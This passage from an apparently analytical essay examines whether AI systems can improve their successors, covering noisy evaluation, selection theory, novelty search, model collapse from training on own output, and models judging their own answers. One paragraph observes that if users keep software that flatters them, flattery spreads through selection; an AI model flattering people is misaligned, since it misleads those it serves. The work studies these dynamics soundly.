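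At an error of 5, the test is still better than tossing a coin, which would lose 0.1 per revision, but the designer would do better to stop revising the program or to demand stronger evidence. At this level of noise, a revision that appears to gain 1 point has an estimated true change of about −0.15, and the estimate doesn't reach zero until the apparent gain is 5. A designer who accepts only revisions that appear to gain more than 5 will accept about 15% of them and gain 0.016 per revision. The designer could also run each test four times and average the results, which halves the error to 2.5 and raises the gain to about 0.05.

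To choose a sensible pass mark, though, the designer must know roughly how noisy the test is and how often revisions fail. They can measure the noise by testing the same version several times. The failure rate may change as the work goes on, because a good program is harder to improve than a bad one. If the average revision starts to lose 1 point instead of 0.2, a perfect test still yields a gain of 0.08 per revision, but the test with an error of 2 now yields a loss of 0.17. That test switches from gain to loss when the average revision loses about 0.41 points. So a loop that has been improving its successors may start to make them worse even though nobody has changed the test.

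### Selection without a score

In Price's equation, w is the number of offspring each parent left. It doesn't have to come from a score, and in nature it doesn't. When a hospital uses an antibiotic, most of the bacteria die, and the few that happen to resist it leave most of the next generation. After enough rounds, the ward has bacteria that are much better at surviving the drug, even though nobody measured their resistance and the doctors wanted the opposite. Frank writes that nature has no knowledge of fitness parameters. Information about which types do well accumulates in the population through changes in their frequencies.

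Through implicit selection, a system can improve its successors without anyone stating a goal, provided that better successors are more likely to last. But selection increases whatever traits go along with survival. If customers keep the software that flatters them, flattery will increase, along with anything else that tends to come with it. When the goal is unstated, the direction of selection therefore depends on what determines which variants survive, and that direction may not be a good one.

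The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that human thought works in a similar way, through "blind variation and selective retention". People try out ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. A blind search can be orderly, though critics often took "blind" to mean random. Someone with twenty unlabelled keys might try them on a door from left to right. This is systematic, but it's blind because a key's position has nothing to do with whether it fits. The choice of which key to keep isn't blind, because it depends on which one opens the door.

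In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) argues that the dispute over Campbell's theory has lasted more than fifty years because neither side defined its terms. He describes each idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. A locksmith who recognises the make of a lock and reaches straight for the right key has produced a "sighted" idea. Most real ideas presumably lie between the locksmith's and those of a person who tries twenty keys without knowing which one fits.

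In Campbell's terms, Thorndike's line-drawers had variation without selective retention. Campbell also held that the knowledge that lets people like the locksmith skip blind trials came from making earlier trials and keeping what worked. I think this is broadly right about locksmiths, though it is hard to test as a claim about all knowledge. If it is right, an AI system that improves its successor by applying a known rule still relies on someone having checked results, possibly long ago.

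Training a neural network looks different because it usually involves one set of weights rather than a population of rivals. But *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that the equation covers this case too. Frank writes a change in parameters as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force, f, is usually the slope of performance, or how fast performance improves as each parameter changes. M rescales the step, b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is random noise. Frank stresses that the formula is a way of dividing up any change, not a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

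Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves the weights in the direction of the slope. It is much less blind than mutation because it finds the direction before taking each step. But it computes the slope from errors the network has just made, so the direction is information about results. Many training programs also use momentum, which keeps the weights moving partly in the direction of earlier steps. Frank counts momentum under b. If no new slopes were computed, momentum would carry the weights a little further in a direction that had been good, perhaps past the point where it stopped being good.

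### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Test results cover only the variants tested, but to choose the next variant well, a designer needs to use those results to predict how untried variants will perform. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, on average across all possible problems, the results provide no information about untried variants.

Wolpert and Macready considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any assignment of scores to candidates, and a search algorithm uses the results so far to pick an untried candidate. They showed that, averaged over every possible problem, all algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. An algorithm that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others. On average, an algorithm that climbs toward better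 scores does no better than one that moves toward worse scores or picks at random.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a simple version based on counting. If there are n inputs with k possible outputs each, and someone has observed the outputs for m inputs, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. Suppose there are ten designs, each either good or bad, and a designer has tested four. The remaining six could turn out in 2⁶, or 64, ways. Any untested design is good in 32 of those and bad in the other 32. Even if the good designs so far were all blue and the bad ones all red, an untested blue design is still good in only half of the 64 cases.

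These theorems allow for improvement by selection even in a world with no patterns, although people sometimes cite them as if they ruled out general improvement. A designer who tests ten candidates and keeps the best will usually end up with a better one than a designer who tests only one. The theorems imply that in such a world every way of choosing which ten to test does equally well, so no designer can learn to search better.

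The real world has patterns, but the No Free Lunch theorems average equally over all possible problems, most of which have none. If a program has measured the validation loss at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, it can estimate the loss at 0.0015 fairly well, because nearby rates usually give similar losses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are inherently biased toward that kind of structure.

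One way to make "structure" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since the shortest program would have to contain nearly the whole list. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if simpler problems are more likely than complex ones, some algorithms beat others on average. But the algorithms with the best guarantees are computable only in the limit, so no one can run them exactly.

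Wolpert and Macready had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that real problems have structure, but said that this alone gives no reason to prefer one algorithm over another, because the algorithm must also reflect the particular structure of those problems. Their point is correct, but it seems to me less damaging than it sounds, because a mild preference for simple patterns is a very weak assumption about the world and appears to be enough for a lot of learning. It is still an assumption, so it counts as knowledge that the learner brings to the problem.

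*From Performance to Understanding* (2025) concludes that people who automate the design of algorithms should look for good algorithms for a particular class of problems rather than the best algorithm overall, since restricting the class supplies structure an algorithm can exploit. A system that designed its own successors could follow the same advice. The successor would have to be worse on some other problems, but these might well be patternless ones that it would never face.

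### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that stating a goal often makes it harder to reach. In evolutionary computation, a program breeds a population of candidate solutions over many generations. Usually the program scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal, and lets the highest scorers reproduce. But the path to a solution may run through candidates that score badly. To escape from a Chinese finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers together, which at first seems to trap them further.

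The main experiment used simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steered it for a fixed time. An existing method called NEAT bred the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal.

Novelty search leaves NEAT in place but changes the score. The program runs each robot and records where it ends up. It then compares this position with those of the other robots in the current population, and with an archive of earlier positions that were unusual when robots first reached them. A robot's novelty, ρ(x), is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

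ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's result, and μᵢ is the i-th nearest result. If k is 2 and the nearest results are 3 and 5 units away, the robot's novelty is 4. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 0.1 and 0.3 units away, has a novelty of only 0.2. Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in the maze, but the idea is the same. If a robot's novelty exceeds a threshold, the program adds its position to the archive. The most novel robots reproduce, with small changes to their networks, and the program repeats the process until a robot finishes within five units of the goal.

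Lehman and Stanley tried both versions, and a third that chose parents at random, on two mazes. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, but in the hard one a robot had to go a long way in an apparently worse direction before it could reach the goal.

| How the program chose parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
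| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the goal-based count for the hard maze as 4.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the goal-based version needed 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. The robots gathered in dead ends near the goal, and the program discarded those that had set off along the right path.

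Novelty search also helped two-legged robots learn to walk in a physics simulation. Over 50 runs, its robots travelled 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres when the program selected directly for distance. Its best robot travelled 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the other method. Early robots mostly fall over, and one that has started to swing its legs may fall sooner than one that topples forward a long way, so selecting for distance can eliminate the beginnings of a walk.

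### Does the goal come back in?

One may object that Lehman and Stanley removed the goal from one place but still relied on it in two others. First, they described each robot by where it finished, and the task was to finish in the right place. If they had described robots by how often they turned left, novelty search would have collected robots with every possible number of left turns, most of them useless. Second, the program checked every robot against the goal to know when to stop. Without that check, it would have treated a robot that solved the maze as one more unusual result and kept searching.

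Lehman and Stanley's own further experiments show how much the description matters. When they described robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different places could now look identical if they were equally far from the goal, so the program overlooked useful intermediate steps. Then they removed two of the outer walls. Robots could now be novel by wandering off into empty space in slightly different directions, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. (Selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100, so it offered no way out.)

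Lehman and Stanley reply that the finishing position carries no information about where the goal is. A robot that never moves can be just as novel as one that solves the maze. The goal-based version used both the finishing position and the goal's location, yet did worse. The description didn't need to be finely tuned, either. When they recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run instead of once at the end, novelty search did about as well as before. It still worked when they divided the maze into sixteen squares and treated all robots in the same square as identical, though it took about three times as many trials. The final check determines when the program stops but doesn't affect which robots reproduce.

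I think the objection is right that the search relied on the researchers' knowledge, since they knew that position mattered in a maze and chose a description that reflected this. But I think the reply is also right that they gave the search no direction, since it reached the goal without any information about which positions were better. The search did collect information about results, because the program had to run every robot to record where it went. Tolman and Honzik's rats similarly learned the layout of a maze before there was any food in it, so neither the rats nor the robots were repeating actions blindly.

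If the aim is to produce a better successor, the final check is more important than it appears in the reply. Novelty search can produce a good candidate, but someone still has to recognise it among thousands of others and put it to use. Lehman and Stanley accept that their method doesn't tend to refine a solution after finding it, and suggest passing promising results to an ordinary goal-based search. They also report that in Mouret's work on a similar maze, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining novelty with closeness to the goal produced more exact ones.

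Designing AI systems is also closer to the maze without walls, because programs can differ from one another in endless useless ways. For such cases, Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum standard. They compare this to natural evolution, where living things have found very different ways to live but all must reproduce. A minimum standard is a goal of a sort, but much looser than a score to maximise, and it would leave room for candidates that look worse at first.

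Novelty search may also produce skills that are useful elsewhere. Velez and Clune (2014, *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*) moved networks that had solved the hard maze into a new one. They measured how much of the new maze the robots covered, then continued the search for 50 generations to see whether those networks explored faster than networks from other sources. They concluded that some general skill had carried over. If so, earlier search can make later search easier, although the experiment tested only small networks in mazes.

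People can also supply the direction during the search. Woolley and Stanley combined novelty search with a person who watched the robots' behaviour on a screen and selected whatever seemed interesting. The person never had to write down a score or say what they were looking for. *OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, later used language models in a similar way, to pick tasks that people would probably find interesting.

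More recent work on self-improving systems still relies mostly on scores, as Chen and colleagues' survey found, but some of it has kept the archive. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps its agents in an archive and can build on agents other than the current best, because a weaker agent may lead to a stronger one. It did better than a version without the archive. But it still tests the agents on coding benchmarks, and higher-scoring agents are more likely to become parents.

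## What happens when a model trains on its own unchecked output?

In closed self-training, a model writes a large body of text, a developer trains a successor on all of it, and the successor writes the training text for the next version. The developer runs no tests like those the Darwin Gödel Machine runs on its agents, and the model neither votes on its answers nor scores them, so good and bad answers count equally. Without selection, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, and any change in quality has to come from differences between models and their successors.

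A language model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so a successor trained on an unlimited sample of a model's output would minimise its loss by copying that model exactly. Zenil (2026) concludes in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* that pure self-imitation produces no improvement. In practice, successors differ from the original because developers alter how the model samples its text, learning methods favour some patterns over others, and samples are finite.

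### Having information and using it

The data processing inequality is a theorem about chains of influence. Suppose M influences X, X influences Y, and M has no other route to Y. Then:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that observing one quantity reveals about another. Let M be the bias of a coin, X a model fitted to ten tosses of it, and Y the tosses the model generates. If six of the ten tosses came up heads, the model generates heads 60% of the time. A successor trained on a million generated tosses can estimate that 60% very precisely, but it learns nothing more about the coin, which may well be fair.

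The same is true of text. A model with no information about a compound's boiling point can still write a thousand confident paragraphs about it, but a successor trained on those paragraphs will have no information about it either. More computing power does not help, since the theorem holds for any way of processing the output. But the theorem assumes that information reaches the successor only through that output. A person who chooses the questions, adjusts the sampling or decides when to stop may also add information.

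The theorem limits how much information a successor can have, but performance also depends on how well a system uses that information. Anyone who sees the number 1,591 has all the information needed to find its prime factors, yet few people could immediately say that they are 37 and 43. Similarly, a model can contain the information needed for a right answer and still usually give a wrong one.

Zenil shows this in a small experiment. Hidden computer programs each produced a string of bits, and several methods had to predict the next 64 bits from the first 16. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on those 16 bits and got 54% right, hardly better than guessing. Another method searched a list of short programs and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the 16 bits. Its predictions improved as the search widened to include longer programs,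 reaching 75% right without any new observations.

However, the list contained programs from the same four families as the hidden programs. This gave the search useful knowledge that the transformer lacked, so part of the search's advantage came from the person who drew up the list.

### Students that did better than their teachers

Developers usually use distillation to train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) instead gave the student the same design as its teacher. Students often did better than their teachers on image and language tasks, and the researchers could repeat the process by making each student the next teacher.

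One explanation is that a teacher's outputs are more informative than labels. The label on a photograph might just be "dog", while the teacher's output might be 90% dog, 8% wolf and 2% cat, so the student also learns what the dog resembles. But the teacher learned these resemblances from real photographs with correct labels, and in some versions the student saw the correct labels too, so the students were making better use of that evidence.

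In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed a method that fits a curve to noisy points while penalising complicated curves. They then refitted the curve repeatedly, each time using the previous curve's values instead of the measured ones. Each round shrinks all the patterns in the curve, the complicated ones fastest. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, where the curve follows the noise, but further rounds cause underfitting, where it misses the real pattern.

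In a simplified version, suppose the data contain a smooth pattern of size 10, which is real, and a jagged pattern of size 4, which is noise. Each fit multiplies the smooth part by 0.9 and the jagged part by 0.5. (In the full analysis these multipliers change from round to round.)

| Curve | Smooth part (truth: 10) | Jagged part (truth: 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 10 | 4 | 16 |
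| First model | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| First student | 8.1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Second student | 7.3 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| Tenth student | 3.1 | 0.002 | 47.1 |

The first student trained on no new data, but it is better than the first model because the method assumes that the true pattern is smooth, which is correct in this example. If the true pattern had been jagged and the noise smooth, the first student would have been worse. A developer also couldn't tell from the curves alone that they should stop after one student, since calculating the last column requires the true values.

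### A coding model trained on its own unchecked programs

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved a language model's code generation by fine-tuning it on its own solutions to about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They sampled one solution per problem and discarded empty answers and one-line stubs, but they did not run the programs or compare them with correct solutions.

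The researchers tested six models on LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of programming problems. The table gives the percentage each model solved on a single attempt.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% |
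| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct's success rate on hard problems rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. With five attempts at each problem, the rate rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model had not simply become better at repeating one approach.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how programs sample tokens from a model. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choices are. The program raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and one below 1 does the opposite. Developers can also truncate the choices, for example by allowing only the ten most likely tokens.

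At some points in a program, which the researchers call locks, only one token is right. At others, called forks, several tokens would work, such as at the start of a function that could use either a loop or recursion. A low temperature helps the model pick the right token at locks but makes it take the same route at every fork. A high temperature lets it try different options at forks but leads to more mistakes at locks.

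Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90% and one wrong token has the other 10%. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls to 75%, and the chance of getting through three such locks falls from 73% to 42%. If training raises the right token's probability to 99%, the same temperature lowers it only to 91%. The chance of getting through three locks is then 75%, so the model can explore at the higher temperature without failing at locks more often than it originally did.

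Training on truncated samples has roughly this effect. The unlikely tokens never appear in the training text, so the model learns to give them less probability. At a lock, almost all the probability then goes to the right token, while at a fork several good tokens remain likely. Changing the temperature of the original model can't do the same, because one temperature applies to locks and forks alike. When Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

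They also tried to make the method fail by sampling at a temperature of 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many of the others broke down into gibberish in several languages. A model trained on this material still scored 48.1%. The model can hardly have learned better programming from such data, so the result supports the view that training reshaped the probabilities of tokens the model already had.

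The researchers did use some information about results. They compared many combinations of temperatures on LiveCodeBench v6, the benchmark for their main results, and the 48.1% is the best score from many combinations of settings and training lengths. This selection probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because tuning the original model achieved very little, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct still rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an older set of problems. But anyone applying the recipe elsewhere would need some way to choose the settings, and a test is the obvious one.

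The main results come from a single round of sampling and training. A second round might help a little, but presumably fewer bad tokens would be left to suppress. The three models that already reason at length before answering gained only 2 to 5 points, perhaps because they had less unused ability.

### When learners teach learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a long chain of learners, each of whom learns a language from sentences the previous learner produced. Every learner starts with the same prior, which is a probability for each possible language. After hearing the previous learner's sentences, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce sentences for the next learner.

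They proved that the chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals the probability the prior gave it, whatever language the chain started with. (Some technical conditions apply, mainly that no language is impossible to reach from another.)

Suppose there are two languages, and the prior gives A 70% and B 30%. Each learner hears one sentence, which takes a particular form 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. If the first speaker uses B, the next learner has a 28% chance of adopting A. The chance is 45% for the learner after that, then 55%, and after ten generations it is just under 70%. If the first speaker uses A, the chance also settles at about 70%. By then, the latest learner's language carries almost no information about the first speaker's. If each learner heard more sentences, the chance would take longer to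 approach 70% but would still settle there.

Learners who always choose the most probable language can instead exaggerate the prior, so that even a mild preference for language A results in nearly everyone speaking it.

*Iterated Learning: Intergenerational Knowledge Transmission Reveals Inductive Biases* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) reports a similar effect in people. Participants learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and each person's answers became the next person's training examples. Most chains of learners ended with a rising straight line, including chains that began with a U-shaped relationship or random pairs. In the wheel experiment, by contrast, each person inherited measured speeds as well as designs, and the wheels improved.

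Converging to the prior would improve a model if the prior were more accurate than the first generation's data, which is why smoothing a noisy curve once more can help. But a chain converges just as strongly to a bad prior. Chen and colleagues describe a study of nine language models revising their document translations, which found that revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Revision moved drafts toward the kind of text the model tends to write instead of fixing each draft's errors.

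### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate text to replace the articles, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting real text. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced narrow, repetitive output, such as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours in response to a prompt about medieval architecture.

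The cause is easiest to see in a normal distribution. Suppose people's heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. A program takes the heights of n people and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It then draws n new heights from the fitted distribution, fits another distribution to those, and repeats.

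The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is slightly too small, by a factor of exactly 1 − 1/n. After t generations:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, the expected variance is 99% of the original after one generation and about 37% after 100. A typical run has only about 13% left by then, because some runs in which the variance stayed high raise the average.

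Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the bias in each estimate, so the average variance over many runs would stay at 100% of its original value. A typical run would still fall to about 36% after 100 generations and eventually approach zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and over many generations the low factors shrink it more than equally likely high factors increase it.

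The centre also drifts, because each fitted mean differs slightly from the one before and nothing corrects the difference. After 100 generations at n = 100 with maximum likelihood, the standard deviation of this accumulated error is about 8 cm. So the last model might reproduce its own training sample very well and still be a bad model of people, generating heights that centre on 178 cm and vary much less than real people's.

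Zenil derives the equivalent result for categories, such as words. Diversity here is the chance that two random draws differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N draws from the previous generation, expected diversity is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − 1/N, each time. If N stays fixed, eventually only one category remains, and which one is random. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

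Larger samples slow the collapse. With a sample size of 10,000, the categories keep about 99% of their diversity after 100 generations. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every generation, they keep about 98% forever. So finite sampling alone does not make collapse inevitable, but at best the successors stay much like the original model.

### Keeping the original data

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues replaced all the training text in every generation. When they kept 10% of the original text, the models declined much less. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers would normally keep all the original text and add new synthetic data to what they already had.

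They compared the two policies mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Each model labels a new batch of examples, with some fresh noise. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the expected error is 100 times that of the first model. If the batches accumulate, the second batch is only half of the pool when it arrives, the third is a third, and so on. The squared errors they add are therefore in proportion to 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Together with the first model's error, the total never exceeds:

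1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The same contrast appeared in experiments with language models trained on short stories, and with models that generate molecules and images. Replacing the data made the models worse, while accumulating it largely prevented the decline.

When data accumulates, the pool grows every generation, so training on all of it takes more computing. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues also tested a version in which the data accumulated but each model could train on only a fixed amount of it. Performance still declined, but slowly.

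These results are good evidence against the fear that synthetic text on the internet must ruin future models, but a much weaker reason to expect self-improvement. In the regression example, accumulation keeps the error from rising above 1.64 times its original level, but the error never falls below the original level. About twice as many real examples would roughly halve the error. Keeping the original data limits how far a successor drifts, but it doesn't supply facts that were missing from those data.

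### Zenil's theorem and experiment

Zenil tries to turn model collapse into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. Let P be the distribution of real data and Qₜ the model's distribution at generation t. The next model trains on a mixture:

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. This includes text by people and results from experiments, simulators and checks whose correctness doesn't depend on the model. Training chooses the next model to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the mixture. Minimising the usual training loss for language models does the same.

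An early version of the paper claimed that collapse must follow whenever αₜ approaches zero. It also claimed that a system autonomous enough to cause an intelligence explosion would meet this condition, because it would need less and less outside help.

The later version contains a counterexample to the mathematical claim. Each generation multiplies the model's expected error by 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is the outside share. Suppose that share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on toward zero. The remaining error is 1/2 of the original after one generation, 1/3 after two and 1/100 after 99, so the model converges to the real distribution. If the share falls much faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, about half of the error never goes away. Convergence depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit.

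Random sampling error also has to shrink, so the counterexample uses larger samples each round, starting with 4, 9 and 16 examples. The number of real examples therefore grows every round, from about 2 in the first sample to about 100 in the 99th, even though their share of the training data shrinks.

A simpler problem with the claim about autonomy is that a system that runs its own experiments needs little human help but still gets plenty of information from outside. Zenil accepts this in the later version and draws a more modest and much better conclusion, applying the argument only to loops whose training targets and evaluations increasingly come from the system itself.

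The experiment compares closed self-training with two open loops, in which the learner receives true bits. It uses 48 hidden programs from the same collection of 11,250 as the prediction task. The learner sees eight bits of a program's output, selects a program that fits them, and then adds one bit of evidence in each of 14 rounds. In closed self-training, the new bit comes from the selected program's output. In one open loop, the learner receives the true bit at a random position. In the other, it queries the true bit where its leading candidates disagree most.

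| Source of new bits | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Hidden program found | Average rounds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own program | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| True bits at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| True bits where candidates disagree | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

The averages count a failure as 15 rounds. In all three conditions, including the closed learner's, the selected programs fitted the accepted evidence perfectly. A developer who monitored only that fit could not have distinguished a learner that had found the right program from one that was still close to guessing.

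The size of the gap is unsurprising, though, because the experiment mostly compares learning from new data with receiving none. A program that predicts a bit and then accepts its own prediction has nothing to correct it. A learner that receives true bits can eliminate every program that disagrees with them. Since 14 yes-or-no facts can distinguish up to 16,384 possibilities, they could in principle identify one program out of 11,250. Zenil calls the source of true bits a verifier, but it supplies the correct answers, while an ordinary verifier would only accept or reject the learner's proposals.

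The paper's subtitle is *The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*. The singularity is a popular name for an intelligence explosion, and symbolic model synthesis means constructing explicit explanations, such as programs or equations, that a system can run and test. The experiment gives little support to the claim that the singularity is not near or to the claim that it requires symbolic model synthesis. The experiment did not train a language model on its own output, and it provides no evidence about dates, which Zenil says the paper does not try to predict. True bits at random positions were enough to produce 99% accuracy, so they account for nearly all the improvement over the closed loop. All three conditions searched explicit programs, including the one that failed, so the comparison can't show that such programs are necessary. Zenil acknowledges that an ordinary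 neural network could learn to do the same job.

The experiment also leaves out the kind of gain that Zhang and colleagues found in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which improved because training changed how it used abilities it already had. The experiment's closed learner added its own predictions to its evidence, which gave it no new reason to prefer another program.

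## Can a system be its own judge?

The closed learner in Zenil's experiment accepted every prediction it made. A more selective model could answer each question many times, judge the answers itself and train its successor only on the ones it approved. It would get no outside information about which answers were right, but some answers would now contribute more than others to the successor's training, so the covariance in Price's equation would no longer have to be zero. The successor could improve if the approved answers were better, on average, than the model's usual answers.

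In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a model g that judges its answers, they define it as:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average quality of a model's answers, such as the share that are correct. û_g is the score that g gives an answer, and w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard. f[w(û_g)] is the generator after reweighting, which makes each answer's probability proportional to its old probability times its weight. If f and g are the same model, the gap is how much the model's results improve when it selects answers using its own scores.

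Suppose a model gets a question right in 50 of 100 attempts. As a judge, it approves 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones. About 57% of what it keeps is right, which makes the gap 7 points. A judge that approved right and wrong answers equally often would have a gap of zero, and one that approved wrong answers more often would have a negative gap. (For a single question, the gap is exactly the selection term in Price's equation, with correctness as the trait and the weight as fitness.)

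For a successor to improve, the gap must be positive, the model's answers must vary (as with any kind of selection), and training must make the successor reproduce the selected answers accurately.

A model may be able to recognise better answers than it usually gives, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. Confirming the factors of 1,591 takes one multiplication, but finding them may take many trials. Judging can also require only a choice between two words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", whereas writing an answer involves a long series of choices, any of which can go wrong.

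### Where models can judge themselves

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models in several families and had each model judge its own answers. The table gives their results for the Qwen-2 models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights.

| Task | Model | Correct before selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | +2.4 points |
| School maths problems | Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | +2.5 points |
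| Trivia questions | Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | +0.8 points |
| Trivia questions | Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles | Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles | Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

The trivia result makes sense because a model that lacks a fact, such as who won a race, has little to check an answer against. The sudoku result is more surprising. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished four-by-four grid in a few seconds, yet only a few of the largest models gained much, and Llama 3 70B did slightly worse after selection. So the gap depends on whether a model can carry out the check, and a model may never have learned a check that is easy in principle.

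The method of judging also mattered. Qwen-1.5 14B lost up to 5.6 points on the maths problems when it only labelled its answers correct or incorrect, but gained about 1.8 points when it gave a short justification with each verdict. Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, though the smallest Qwen-2 model gained between 3 and 5 points under some settings and lost more than 6 under another.

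They also paired different models as generator and judge. A stronger judge produced a larger gap for the same generator. The gap shrank when the same judge assessed stronger generators, because their mistakes are harder to detect. A developer who used the same model to judge a long line of successors could therefore expect its judgments to become less useful as the successors improved.

Updating the judge along with the generator did not sustain the gains either. Song and colleagues repeated the process with four Qwen-1.5 models, training each successor on answers its predecessor had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models than in smaller ones. In the first round, two models improved by more than their gap, but the extra gain came from learning to write the final answer in the format the benchmark required, which accuracy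 alone can't distinguish from better reasoning.

The successors' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of k attempts was right. Over the rounds, the share of questions solved rose when k was small but fell when k was large, so the successors got their typical answers right more often but lost some rare right ones. This loss did not occur when true labels replaced the model's own verdicts, but it did when a larger model judged the answers, because that model also approved some wrong answers and the successors then concentrated on them.

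### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight models on sentences stating them. They then tested separately whether each model could supply the cure and whether it could judge if a proposed cure was correct.

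The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, but it reopened when the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. The training loss did not show when the gap appeared or closed.

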